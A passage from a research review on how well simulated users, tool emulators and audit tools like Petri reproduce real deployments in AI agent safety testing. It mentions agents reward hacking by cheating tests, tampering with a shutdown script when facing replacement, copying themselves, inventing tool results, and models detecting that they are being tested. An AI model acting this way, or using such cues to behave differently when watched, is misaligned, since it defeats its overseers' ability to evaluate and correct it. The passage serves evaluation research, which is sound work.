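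### Searching for failures and estimating how often they happen

The usual defence of hard scenarios, and a good one, is that they are meant to find failures rather than estimate how often failures happen. In the storage example, one real request in 1,000 leads to a high-risk failure. An evaluator would need about 10,000 randomly sampled real requests to find ten such failures, but only about 50 runs with high-risk scenarios. Random sampling is impractical for the rarest failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations, which would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. They regard stress tests as crucial for such cases.

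OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that 17.8% of the model's responses to challenging prompts about harassment were unsafe. From representative conversations, OpenAI estimated that about 0.056% of its responses in ordinary use would be. The first rate is more than 300 times the second, and OpenAI warns in the card that error rates on the challenging prompts "are not representative of average production traffic". It repeats the warning in the card for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also uses difficult examples from real traffic to test whether its models act safely when they have tools, so the same caution applies to those scores.

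The defence supports the claim that a failure can happen, which gives developers something to fix. It does not justify quoting the percentage of failed scenarios as a failure rate in deployment. It also gives only limited support to claims that one agent is safer than another, since their ranking may depend on the mix of scenarios. When the aim is to find failures, the number of different failures found and the effort needed to find each one are more informative than the percentage, which an evaluator can raise or lower by adding harder or easier scenarios.

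### People and simulated users on tau-bench

In many tests another language model also plays the user. The most detailed comparison of these simulated users with people comes from tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents for an airline and an online shop. The agent has to follow company policy while it changes orders or reservations in a database, and it succeeds if the database ends up in the expected state. Ordinary software runs the tools, so researchers can replace the simulated customer with a person without changing anything else.

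*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 adults in the United States, recruited online. Each person received a written role, such as a customer who wants a one-way flight from New York to Seattle, chatted with an agent running on GPT-5.2, and then rated the agent in a survey. Three separate groups of participants covered all 165 tasks, so the researchers could measure how much people differ from one another.

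To summarize the comparison, the researchers created the User-Sim Index, which runs from 0 to 100. It is the average of six scores:

USI = (*D*₁ + *D*₂ + *D*₃ + *D*₄ + 100(1 − ECE) + Eval) / 6.

The first four scores compare simulated and real users on communication style, how they give out information, how they ask for and give clarification, and how they react to errors. ECE, the expected calibration error, is the average gap between the agent's success rates with simulated and real users across tasks of different difficulty. Eval measures how closely the simulated users' survey answers match those of people.

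Each behaviour score averages several simple measurements. If a behaviour occurs at rate *M* among simulated users and *H* among people, its score is 100 × 2 min(*M*, *H*) / (*M* + *H*), which equals 100 when the rates are identical. For example, 49.0% of GPT-4o's messages and 15.3% of people's messages contained a polite expression such as "please" or "thanks", which gives a score of about 48.

The best simulated user, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while the groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. More capable models were not reliably better at simulating users, except within OpenAI's GPT series, so newer models alone may not close the gap.

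The difference comes from how people and simulated users write to the agent. In the transcripts, 29.0% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's. In one task, a customer wanted to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, the person typed "Daiki Johnson 80273" and later answered a question about the order with "I am not sure". GPT-4o, playing the same customer, gave these details in full sentences, volunteered that it did not remember the order number, and finished in three turns, while the person took eight. When an agent made a mistake, people were more likely to complain, while simulated users more often apologized or politely suggested something else.

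This made the agent's job easier. It succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated users. Most general-purpose models raised the success rate when they played the user. Four models trained to imitate users or human conversation lowered it, but Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop to those models' trouble following the complicated role instructions rather than to greater realism.

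Simulated users also rated the agent too favorably in the survey. GPT-5.1, which the researchers examined closely, rated the agent's resemblance to a human 1.11 points higher than people did on a three-level scale. It also gave higher ratings for the overall interaction and for willingness to use the agent again, but slightly lower ratings for task completion. In a safety test, a simulated user's lack of complaints is therefore poor evidence that a real user would have been satisfied.

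The participants, however, were paid to play customers and lost nothing if the agent booked the wrong flight. The researchers also used a language model to remove conversations in which a participant had not followed the role or had answered the survey carelessly. When they checked this filter on 51 conversations, it rejected six of the 40 that a researcher had accepted. Some filtering was necessary, but it may have removed people who behaved like careless customers. The real gap could therefore be larger than the measured one.

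A second study on tau-bench shows that the gap between simulated and real success rates depends on who the real users are. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 of the shop tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent. The agent succeeded with 50.6% of white Americans who spoke Standard American English and 39.4% of Black Americans who spoke African American Vernacular English. The gap averaged 11.7 percentage points for the first group and 20.3 for the second, a difference that a test with one simulated user can miss completely.

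The simulated success rates were also too low for some tasks and too high for others. On tasks the agent always failed with a simulated user, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with Americans, while on tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time. Part of the first gap is probably chance, because the researchers sorted the tasks by five simulated runs each, and an agent that completes a task 20% of the time will fail five times in a row about a third of the time. Chance in those runs explains less of the second gap and none of the difference between dialects, since both groups did the same tasks.

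### Careless, hostile and vague users

These studies measured whether the agent completed its task, not whether it did anything unsafe. Their results are still relevant to safety because an agent often depends on the user to prevent a mistake. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users. They blamed the user alone for 62.2% of the failures with people but only 40.0% of those with simulated users. People misunderstood the task or did only part of what it required.

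Suppose the storage agent asks before deleting the finance backup in 90% of runs and deletes it without asking in the other 10%. A simulated office manager reads the question carefully and always says no, so the firm loses its accounts in 10% of runs. If a third of real managers would reply "fine, go ahead" without checking, the firm would lose its accounts in 40% of runs, even though the agent behaves the same way. In the formula, careful and careless managers are different kinds of situation, and careless managers had a share of zero in the test.

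This problem is hard to fix by instructing the simulated user to behave worse. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and show frustration after errors. On 50 tasks, its politeness moved closer to the human level, but it expressed uncertainty in 13% of messages, compared with 7% before and 6% for people. Its overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

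Shim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, had more success with a separate module for each kind of difficult behaviour. Their simulated users ask for services the agent can't provide, wander off topic, lose patience or send incomplete messages, which the software creates by shortening messages in the style of real chats or cutting them off partway. On booking tasks, GPT-4.1-mini succeeded 92.7% of the time with cooperative users and 76.1% with users who both wandered off topic and sent incomplete messages. When the researchers only described the same behaviour in the user's prompt, success fell from 93.5% to 87.6%. Nine human raters preferred the modular version to the prompted one about 70% of the time, but they didn't compare it with real customers.

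Some of the resulting errors matter for safety. When users asked for unavailable services, the model Qwen3-235B much more often invented the result of a tool call it had never made. A customer might then believe the agent had cancelled a payment when it had not.

Even these difficult users are more helpful than many real ones. Shim and colleagues wanted to be sure that any failure was the agent's fault, so their software tracks what the user has said and ensures that the user eventually gives all the necessary information. That makes sense for measuring an agent's skill, but the storage case is dangerous because the office manager never mentions that the finance backup is the only copy, and perhaps doesn't know.

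A user's carelessness can also be a standing habit rather than something typed during the test. *AgentTrap* (2026) tests agents that use malicious third-party add-ons. In some runs, files describe a solo developer who dislikes confirmation requests, tolerates passwords written into code and would rather ship than review. None of the files contains a harmful request. These runs examine whether such preferences make the agent easier to attack, which a test with a blank user profile can't measure.

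Many safety tests, including Jia and colleagues', simulate a user who applies pressure in every run, which most customers don't do. Such hostile users can make an agent look too dangerous, while simulated ordinary users can make it look too safe, so an average over both may be wrong in either direction. The artificial pressure may also lead the agent to suspect that it is being tested.

Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated users for broad comparisons, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from every field to check whether the agents' ranking stays the same. For a safety test, the smaller set would need to include tasks in which an agent asks for permission, because a real user's careless answer can make an otherwise safe run unsafe.

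## How accurately a language model predicts what a tool would return

Realistic tasks and users can't make up for simulated tools that behave unlike real ones. In 2026, several research groups measured how accurately language models can predict what a tool would return. Most of them wanted to train agents in simulated environments rather than test their safety, but both uses require the emulator to make these predictions.

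### The emulator's job

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, use the term "text world model" for anything that takes a state and an action and returns a text description of the state that follows. A tool emulator also has to write the reply that the agent reads. Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *EnvSimBench*, describe the two outputs with two functions:

*s*′ = *T*(*s*, *a*; *ξ*) and *o* = *O*(*s*, *a*; *ξ*).

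The state before the call is *s*, the tool call is *a*, the new state is *s*′ and the reply is *o*. Anything else the software reads while it runs, such as the time, is *ξ*. Given the same *s*, *a* and *ξ*, ordinary software always produces the same *s*′ and *o*, which an emulator has to predict.

In the storage case, if *a* deletes the 140 gigabytes of renderings, *s*′ no longer contains them and usage falls from 1,960 to 1,820 gigabytes. The reply *o* may be only a confirmation that the deletion succeeded, so it can be correct even if the emulator has the new state wrong. Nobody will notice the error until the agent asks about something that depends on that state.

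The emulator can make up its first file list, which may contain almost anything an architecture firm might store, but each later reply has to agree with the earlier ones and with the tool's rules. The emulator wrongly invents a fact if it reports deleting a second folder that the agent never named. It breaks a constraint if it deletes a folder it had listed as read-only, or requires an approval that the service doesn't. It fails to track a change if it still reports 1,820 gigabytes after the agent has also deleted the finance backup.

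Liu and colleagues found similar errors in current models. In one test, a tool call requested an analysis of Toyota's shares, and DeepSeek-V3.2 also returned a complete analysis of Sony's. In another, four of six models rejected a call submitting three valid wildlife observations. Three of the four rejected ordinary latitudes as invalid, and the fourth rejected the observations as duplicates made within a minute of each other, although they were more than eleven days apart. DeepSeek-V3.2 also rejected a request to mark a task as completed, giving the reason that it was "already completed", although the state in its prompt listed the task as in progress.

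### EnvSimBench

These cases come from a benchmark of 400 tool calls in 167 small software environments, such as a system for managing mutual funds. An agent made the calls, a Python program executed them, and the researchers saved each reply along with the state before and after. They then gave seven language models the earlier state, the call and the tool's source code. Each model had to write the reply and list every change to the state.

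Liu and colleagues score the two outputs separately. Feedback Match is the share of replies that are identical to the real one. For Config Match, software applies the model's list of changes to the old state and checks whether the result is identical to the real new state. Of the 400 calls, 100 change nothing because they fail or only look something up. The other 300 make between one and twelve changes.

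The table gives Config Match, in percent. The last column shows a second run in which the models could reason at length before answering.

| Model | No change | State changes | Five or more changes | State changes, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100 | 10.0 | 2.7 | 19.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99 | 17.3 | 6.0 | 19.7 |
| GLM-5 | 100 | 21.3 | 11.3 | 22.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 22.7 | 9.3 | 24.0 |
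| GPT-5.4 | 100 | 22.7 | 12.0 | 22.7 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 99 | 22.7 | 10.7 | 22.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 100 | 23.0 | 10.7 | 24.7 |

The models almost always correctly predicted when nothing should change, but they got at most about a quarter of the real updates right. Reasoning nearly doubled DeepSeek-V3.2's score and made little difference to the other models' scores.

Accuracy falls quickly, though not steadily, as a call makes more changes to the state. In a larger set with 100 calls for each number of changes, the models correctly predicted 53–81% of updates with one change, 22–39% with two and 1–6% with five, but 6–24% with seven. Some large updates are easy because they are repetitive. For example, blocking ten consecutive dates in a rental calendar makes ten changes that all follow one pattern. Confirming a one-time password makes only five changes, but they are in three different parts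 of the state, and all seven models got it wrong.

The agent would not notice many of the errors, because the reply it sees can be correct even when the simulated state is wrong. GPT-5.4 wrote exactly the right reply for 75.7% of the calls that changed the state, but it got the new state right for only 22.7%. Liu and colleagues report that when GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on updates with three or more changes, 50–64% of the failures still came with a correct reply. Their breakdown by number of changes mostly gives higher shares, such as 73–90% at five changes, so the overall figure may understate the problem.

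The models were especially likely to leave out new records. When they got an update of three or more changes wrong and it should have added something to the state, they omitted an addition in 68–79% of cases. One tool records the return of borrowed equipment and creates a log entry. Of the six models whose answers Liu and colleagues describe, five left out the log entry and the sixth gave it the wrong identifier.

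Exact matching makes these results look worse than they would be for a safety test. In the password example, Qwen3.5 found all five changes and failed only because its timestamp was 34 seconds off. Between 23% and 28% of the failures on updates with three or more changes involved a timestamp or another value that the software generates as it runs, which a model can't work out from the code. But even if all of those failures counted as successes, GPT-5.4's score on those updates would rise only from 19% to about 42%.

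Feedback Match can also be too strict. Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched only 15% of the replies to failed calls, largely because it wrote the error message without the structured record around it. Some groups of calls are also small. The original benchmark has only four calls with twelve changes, so one answer moves that group's score by 25 percentage points.

In other respects the test is easier than ordinary emulation. The models had the source code and a complete, correct state for every call, while an emulator like ToolEmu's works from a description of the tool and has to reconstruct the state from the conversation.

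### AgentWorldBench and GlobeBench

Two other benchmarks come closer to that situation because they give the model the history of the interaction. AgentWorldBench, which Alibaba's Qwen team introduced in *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), contains 2,170 replies from real environments, including command lines, web searches and phone apps. Its scoring is less strict than exact matching. The result of a calculation or the contents of a file written earlier in the session must match the real reply, but a software version or the contents of a file that existed beforehand only have to be plausible. A timestamp or process number can be any valid value.

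A judge model compares each prediction with the real reply and scores its format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and completeness. A model that the Qwen team trained to make these predictions had the highest average, 58.7 out of 100, and GPT-5.4 scored 58.3. These scores are average ratings, not percentages of correct replies. Factual accuracy scored lowest of the five qualities. Web search was the hardest environment, with a best score of 37.8, compared with about 70 for structured tool calls.

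The Qwen team also wrote programs to check specific abilities, and these results are easier to interpret. In command-line sessions, GPT-5.4 correctly reproduced 88.7% of errors, such as the message for trying to delete a file that doesn't exist. It passed only 53.7% of the checks that depended on a change made earlier in the session. An evaluator who tried only obvious errors, as in an extreme condition test, would overestimate this emulator's accuracy.

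*GLOBEBENCH* (Saban, Bannur and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 1,632 tasks. In each task, a model reads a series of actions and replies, then predicts the result of one more action. The answer fails if any value is wrong. GPT-6 Astra solved 49.6% of the tasks, and Grok 4.6, in second place, solved 28.1%. There were 631 tasks that no model solved. More than half of the wrong answers contained an incorrect value, often in a well-formed reply.

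Across all 20 models, the average success rate was 43.5% when the action changed nothing, about 27% when it changed only things it named, and 5.1% when it also changed something it did not name. In the storage case, checking the free space changes nothing. Deleting a folder changes the folder, which the call names, but might also break a link that a client uses, which the call doesn't name.

But the 5.1% is a poor estimate for a typical sandbox, because nearly all the tasks behind it are artificial audits with long answers, and many require the model to track hidden values over hundreds of turns. Petri conversations have a default limit of 30 turns. The average success rate was 42.3% when the answer depended on something at most 40 turns back, and 11.4% when it depended on something earlier. The published totals imply that GPT-6 Astra solved between 72% and 80% of the tasks that depended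 on something at most 40 turns back. The drop disappeared when Saban and colleagues compared short and long tasks built from the same template, so distance alone may not explain why the long ones are hard.

Refusals are another problem for safety tests, because testing whether an agent would misuse a network scanner requires an emulator that will write the scanner's output. Four Claude models refused some of the tasks, nearly always because of safeguards against cyberattacks, and Saban and colleagues counted each refusal as a failure. Claude Fable 5 refused 1,309 of the 1,632 tasks.

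### How errors add up over a run

A trajectory contains many replies, so even a small error rate per reply can affect most runs. If each reply is right with probability *p*, given that all earlier ones were right, then all *n* replies are right with probability *p*ⁿ. For 20 replies, this is about 82% at 99% accuracy per reply, 36% at 95%, and 12% at 90%.

The calculation assumes that every reply is equally hard to predict, which is unrealistic. Suppose a run has 17 lookups, which change nothing, and three calls that each make a single change. On the original EnvSimBench calls, GPT-5.4 was right 100% of the time for calls that made no change and 60% of the time for calls that made one. At those rates, it would get all 20 results right in about 22% of runs. All of the errors would come from the three calls that make changes, so the average accuracy over all 20 calls is a poor guide to how reliable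 the run is.

Accuracy also differs between scenarios. If per-step accuracy is 100% in half of them and 90% in the other half, the average is still 95%, but 56% of 20-step runs are entirely correct, compared with 36% if accuracy is 95% in every scenario. The 36% estimate is therefore too pessimistic when errors cluster in a few difficult scenarios.

None of the three benchmarks measures what happens after a first mistake, because each prediction starts from a correct state or history. In a simulated sandbox, a wrong reply stays in the transcript, and both the agent and the emulator rely on it in later steps. Suppose the emulator reports 1,820 gigabytes in use after the storage agent has deleted both the renderings and the finance backup. The agent has freed 350 gigabytes, enough for the task, but the reported figure makes it look like only 140. The agent may then delete the staff photographs,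 and the judge will blame it for a deletion that the emulator's arithmetic error caused.

### Which errors change a safety verdict

A single emulator mistake can reverse the judge's verdict on whether a run is safe, though many mistakes may have no effect on it. The table sorts errors by their effect on the verdict.

| Effect of the error | Example in the storage case | Likely effect on the verdict |
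|---|---|---|
| Hides a consequence | The emulator says the finance backup is in a recycle bin, which this service doesn't have | The deletion looks reversible, so the judge may call an unsafe run safe |
| Invents a safeguard | The emulator rejects the deletion because an administrator must approve it | The agent can't do the damage it would have done with the real tool |
| Invents a temptation | The emulator reports too little free space, so the agent keeps deleting | The judge may call the run unsafe although the agent would have stopped in time |
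| Makes no difference | The emulator gives the wrong time for the deletion | None |

The most worrying errors involve side effects, which safety tests often look for and language models predict worst. An agent usually knows what it asked a tool to do, but the danger is often in what else happens, such as a broken link or a payment that triggers an overdraft. Models tend to miss these effects, which involve new records or changes that the tool call doesn't name. If the simulated output leaves out a harm, a judge who reads only the transcript can't count it.

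Evidence is mixed on how often models invent safeguards. In GlobeBench, the models predicted an error in only 1.2% of cases where the action should have had a normal result. *MCP-Persona* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) found a much higher rate in a simulator based only on the tools' documentation. The simulator rejected 13 of 25 calls that the real tools had accepted, and it accepted 8 of 25 that they had rejected. GlobeBench supplies a history of how each tool behaves, which may explain part of the difference.

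An invented safeguard can also make an agent look less safe. If the emulator requires an administrator's approval to delete a folder, the agent might search for the administrator's password. The judge would label that unsafe, even though the real service would have deleted the folder without approval. The trajectory would still be evidence that the agent can respond to a refusal this way, but not of how often it causes trouble with this service.

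A simulated tool reply that tempts an agent to act unsafely can show that a failure is possible, provided that a real tool could plausibly give the same reply. ToolEmu's adversarial mode creates such situations on purpose. The result is harder to defend if the situation is impossible, for example if the agent deletes a folder again because the simulator keeps listing it after deletion.

Errors in opposite directions can partly or fully cancel. If invented temptations add four failures to 100 runs and invented safeguards prevent four others, the failure rate will be right even though eight verdicts are wrong. Errors can also distort comparisons between agents, because a cautious agent that checks the free space after every deletion gives the emulator more chances to make a mistake than one that deletes two folders and stops. None of these benchmarks measures how often an error would change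 a safety verdict, so their accuracy figures can't be converted directly into an error in the failure rate.

### Remedies and their limits

One remedy is to store the state outside the emulator. For each call, software gives the emulator the current list of files and applies the changes it returns. The software can also add up the file sizes, so the space in use always matches the list. The emulator no longer has to reconstruct the state from a long conversation, but it can still miss a side effect or ignore information in its prompt. EnvSimBench tested this arrangement, and most state updates were still wrong.

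Training a model to simulate tools has helped somewhat. Liu and colleagues trained a small model on 6,230 recorded calls and raised its overall Config Match to 45.3%, above the 42.3% of the best general model in their main test. But it correctly predicted only 2% of the updates with five changes. The Qwen team trained two models on more than ten million recorded interactions. The smaller one scored 56.4 on AgentWorldBench, less than three points behind the best, but it solved only 14.5% of GlobeBench and placed 15th of 20. It faced newer competitors on GlobeBench, but the stricter scoring probably mattered too, since a plausible reply with one wrong value gets no credit.

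A more thorough solution is to have a language model write the tools as programs before the test, as in Jia and colleagues' experiments. Wang and colleagues did this for applications that require a personal account, such as Slack and Instagram. They called the real tools through test accounts, including with deliberately invalid requests, and recorded the replies. A language model then used the records to write a Python program for each tool, with the form

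*f*: (*C*, *x*) → (*C*′, *y*),

where *C* is the stored state, *x* the call, *C*′ the new state and *y* the reply. The program will therefore remember a deletion, as long as the code for deleting is correct.

The researchers compared these programs with the real tools on 50 recorded calls to the workplace platform Lark, half of which had succeeded. The programs correctly accepted or rejected 94% of the calls, compared with 58% for the simulator based on documentation. The sample is small and comes from one platform, and the test measures agreement on success or failure, not on every detail. The researchers also reconstructed the exact state before each call. This separates mistakes in the code from missing data, but it makes the test easier than a long run. The method requires access to the real tool, and the programs may be wrong about any behaviour that the recorded calls did not cover.

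A simulator doesn't need to predict a tool's reply if it has a recording of the same call. In *Firefly*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded calls to 993 real tools and built a simulator that searches the recordings. If it finds an identical call, it returns the saved reply. Otherwise, a language model reads the most similar recorded calls and either reuses a saved reply, writes a new one based on them, or returns an error.

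The simulator responded to 124,765 calls. It returned a byte-for-byte copy of a real reply for 51.5% of them, a newly written reply for 13.8%, and an error for 34.7%. Excluding errors, 78.9% of the replies were copies of real ones.

For training, Lu and colleagues consider the errors a reasonable precaution, since every task has a known solution in the recordings. In failed runs, about two thirds of the calls differed substantially from the recorded ones, which suggests that the errors mostly affected calls that were wrong anyway. But about 14% of the calls in successful runs also differed substantially, so a call can be unusual without being bad. In a safety test, the unusual calls may matter most. If the agent tries something harmful that isn't in the recordings, the simulator will probably return an error, adding a safeguard that the real tool might not have.

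Replay also works badly for tools that keep state between calls. Lu and colleagues kept only tools that need no login and keep no such state, such as one that looks up a domain's registration date. A saved file list is no use after the storage agent deletes a folder, because the correct list depends on what the agent has done. Records from real deployments can give an emulator better examples to imitate, but they don't remove this dependence.

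For the storage case, the best option is probably an executable environment filled beforehand with realistic file names and contents generated by a language model. This would be less convenient than full simulation, but it would handle deletions correctly. The choice is harder for a hospital's record system or a city's traffic control, because an evaluator may not know the rules well enough to program them. An emulator's output would also depend on guesses about those rules, and wrong guesses can look as convincing as right ones.

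## Whether people and models can tell the simulation from reality

Face validity and the Turing test both depend on how a simulation's output looks to a reader. They are therefore easy to apply to a simulated sandbox, where all the output is text, but a wrong but plausible reply can pass both.

### Expert ratings

Li and colleagues report that human raters reviewed failures flagged by ToolEmu and accepted 68.8% of them as real-world risks. This share is called the precision of the flags. If ToolEmu flags an agent for deleting a folder, for example, there is roughly a two-in-three chance that a person would agree.

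Precision doesn't measure how many failures ToolEmu missed. Suppose it flags 240 of 1,000 runs and people accept 165 of the flags, a precision of 68.8%. With that same precision, ToolEmu would have found every failure if the other 760 runs were all safe, but only 165 of 465, or 35%, if 300 of them contained a failure.

The remaining 31.2% is usually called a false discovery rate, the share of flags that are wrong, but Li and colleagues call it a "false positive rate". That term normally means the share of safe runs that a test wrongly flags. In the example, 75 flags are wrong, so the false positive rate would be 9% if ToolEmu missed no failures (835 safe runs) and 14% if it missed 300 (535 safe runs). The 31.2% also doesn't show why the raters rejected a flag. The emulator may have written an implausible reply, or the judge may have misread a harmless action, and each problem needs a different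 fix.

Some later ratings are higher. Three graduate students with a background in agent safety gave samples from *ATBench* (2026), a collection of synthetic agent trajectories, an average of 4.09 on a scale from 1 (clearly unrealistic) to 5 (realistic). Tool definitions scored highest, probably because most of them came from real public interfaces. User requests scored lower because simulated users tend to put all the background into one message.

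*LLMs as Scalable, General-Purpose Simulators For Evolving Digital Agent Training* (2025) had three computer scientists check simulated websites and phone apps. For websites, their approval of the simulated states was 95.2% for one version of the simulator and 87.5% for another. In EnvSimBench, by contrast, language models got at most about a quarter of the real state changes exactly right. The tasks differ and exact matching is much stricter, but people checking a simulation without the real software would also miss many errors. They could see that a bank balance is plausible without knowing that the real bank would have deducted a fee.

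The raters in these two studies were computing experts, not daily users of the simulated systems. An average of 4.09 is also hard to interpret without knowing how real trajectories would score on the same scale.

### Realism win rate

A Turing test compares simulated transcripts with real ones. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes one run at the UK's AI Security Institute, using records of its staff working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A language model summarized the task in each record, and Petri's auditor then simulated the same tasks. The researchers had noticed that the auditor often invented suspiciously convenient tools and obviously fake replies, so they built an improved version with a detailed system prompt and tools modelled on Claude Code's. Language models then read pairs of transcripts in random order and picked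 the one more likely to be a test.

On ordinary tasks, most models did worse than chance at telling the improved simulation from reality. The best, a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. But all the models tended to recognize simulated scenarios that gave the agent a chance to sabotage safety research. Souly and colleagues explain this by distinguishing environment-driven cues, such as a fake-looking tool reply, from task-driven cues, which come from the situation itself. Better simulation can remove environment-driven cues, but task-driven cues remain as long as the test uses a situation that agents rarely meet in deployment.

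Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, turned the comparison into a score called the realism win rate. They pair one test transcript with each of *N* deployment transcripts. A discriminator, which is a language model that knows one of the two comes from a test, ranks them by realism. If *w*ⱼ is 1 when it ranks the test transcript as more realistic in pair *j*, and 0 otherwise, the win rate is

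*W* = (1/*N*) Σⱼ *w*ⱼ.

The win rate *W* is 1 minus the discriminator's accuracy, so the 62% accuracy in the institute's study corresponds to a win rate of 38%. At 0% the discriminator spots the test every time, and at 50% it does no better than guessing. A rate far above 50% means that the discriminator detects a difference between the test and reality but mislabels which is which, not that the test is more realistic than reality.

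When Kissane and colleagues tried the simpler method of having a model rate one transcript at a time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes confidently labelled real coding sessions as tests. The same label on a simulated session therefore proves little. They also tried hiding one test among many real transcripts, but the model could pick it out because it differed from the others, for instance by being unusually long, without recognizing it as a test.

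### Real materials for the auditor

Kissane and colleagues mainly studied reward hacking, where an agent gets credit for a task by cheating. In each of five scenarios, a user asks a coding agent to fix a bug without changing the tests. No correct program could pass one of those tests. Sonnet 4.5 served as auditor, agent and discriminator. Across 50 audits, ordinary Petri had an average win rate of 4.6% against real Claude Code sessions. When the researchers gave the auditor a library of real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases to copy or adapt, the win rate rose to 32.8%, but the rate of reward hacking did not change significantly.

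The discriminator's written reasoning shows which features had made the tests recognizable. With the library, descriptions of the test transcript as "too clean" became much less common, and mentions of unrealistic users or artificial pressure also declined. Mentions of inconsistent tool results rose slightly, probably because the auditor had a more complicated codebase to keep track of. A richer setting can therefore expose an emulator's weakness at remembering state.

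Some materials in the library closely matched the scenarios, such as a real bug from a plotting program for a scenario about plotting. Less relevant materials worked only slightly worse. The same approach in chat, giving the auditor examples of real users' messages, brought little improvement in tests for flattery.

The library also failed in a scenario where the agent learns that a newer model will replace it and has a chance to tamper with the shutdown script. The win rate stayed near 0% even with the library. In the original scenario, the agent worked through a queue of small coding problems until an alert announced its termination. The researchers rewrote this as a detailed research project with a complex task, which raised the win rate to 15.0%. Adding the library to the rewritten version raised it only to 19.3%, so the situation itself had been the main sign that the scenario was simulated.

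Real situations can also look like tests. Kissane and colleagues paired real transcripts with each other and found that Sonnet 4.5 was most likely to mistake a conversation for a test if the user had asked for something harmful. Gemini 3 Pro had less of this bias. A test about harmful requests may therefore have a low win rate partly because the discriminator wrongly treats such requests as a sign of a test. Such tests should be compared with real conversations that are equally harmful, but these are hard to collect. The study's two reference sets contained only 25 and 30 transcripts.

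### Petri's filter, critique refinement and Dish

Petri 2.0 added a realism filter, a classifier that targets environment-driven cues, such as a user who behaves implausibly or a temptation that looks planted. It is meant to leave task-driven cues alone, such as an agent's unusual authority, because many scenarios need them. Anthropic acknowledges that the boundary is unclear and that the filter sometimes blocks too much or too little. On Claude models, the filter produced a median reduction of 37.2% in how often agents said they were being tested. Rewriting the scenarios reduced it by 21.7%, and combining the two reduced it by 47.3%.

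*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a more thorough method called critique refinement. The auditor drafts its next message or tool reply, and a copy of the agent under test explains how to make the draft look more like real use. The auditor then revises the draft, and the copy keeps the version it judges more realistic. In the main experiment, four drafts each go through two rounds of this process at every turn, and a knockout tournament then selects one of the four results.

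The same researchers tested the Dish add-on on 12 coding scenarios and 12 rephrased versions. The table gives realism win rates in percent, with the agent's own model as the discriminator.

| Agent's model | General scenarios, ordinary Petri | General scenarios, critique refinement | Coding scenarios, ordinary Petri | Coding scenarios, Dish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 26 | 9 | 21 |
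| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2 | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1 | 6 | 0.1 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14 | 23 | 1 | 3 |

Critique refinement roughly tripled the win rate for the two Claude models, but every win rate was far below 50%. The gains from Dish were statistically significant only for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. Using both methods in the coding scenarios gave every model its highest win rate, which was only 9% for GPT-5.5.

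Most of the coding scenarios involve high stakes, such as an opportunity for the agent to copy itself to another computer, so the low win rates could be due to cues in the task rather than in the simulated environment. To test this, Ahlqvist and colleagues took the opening message from each of 50 real Claude Code sessions, had the auditor simulate the rest, and compared the result with the original session. For Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, the best single method still had a win rate below 20%. The simulated environment was therefore recognizable even when the task was real and harmless.

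This is a much worse result than the near-chance accuracy that Souly and colleagues found on ordinary tasks. The two studies used different simulators and different real sessions, but stronger discriminators probably explain part of the gap. In another experiment by Ahlqvist and colleagues, ordinary Petri had a win rate of 66% with the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, 12% with Sonnet 4.6 and 3% with Opus 4.7. Each model was both agent and discriminator, but Kissane and colleagues had found that changing the discriminator made a large difference and changing the agent made little. A win rate therefore depends on the discriminator as well as the simulation, so a simulator that passes with today's models may fail with later ones.

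The same model both improves the transcripts and compares them with real ones, so the gains could come from quirks in that model's judgments. To check, the researchers had GPT-5.5 compare the coding transcripts made for Opus 4.8, and had Opus 4.8 compare those made for GPT-5.5. The percentages changed, but critique refinement and Dish each still beat ordinary Petri, and combining them still worked best.

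With the added realism, the auditor may drift away from what it was supposed to test. In one scenario, the agent is the shopping assistant of an illegal drug market. In ordinary Petri, the auditor states this in the system prompt and has the user ask for a drug at once. After refinement, the prompt reads like one from normal shop software and the user writes like a regular customer, which still tests the same thing. But in a few of the refined audits of GPT-5.5, the agent did routine work until the turns ran out, and the auditor never got to the test. On a scale from 0 to 1, the score for following the scenario fell from 0.88 to 0.73 for GPT-5.5 and by less for the other models. The win rate also rose in scenarios where the auditor stayed close to its instructions, so drift does not explain the whole gain.

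Win rates don't always rank simulators consistently. On the re-created sessions with Opus 4.7, the discriminator preferred Dish to ordinary Petri in 59.2% of direct comparisons, but against the real sessions Dish won 13.6% of the time and ordinary Petri 15.8%. The gap between 13.6% and 15.8% could be due to chance, but the same contradiction appeared within individual tasks. One simulator may have better prompts and the other more believable tool replies, and the discriminator's choice may depend on which difference stands out in a given pair.

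### OpenAI's simulated tools for coding agents

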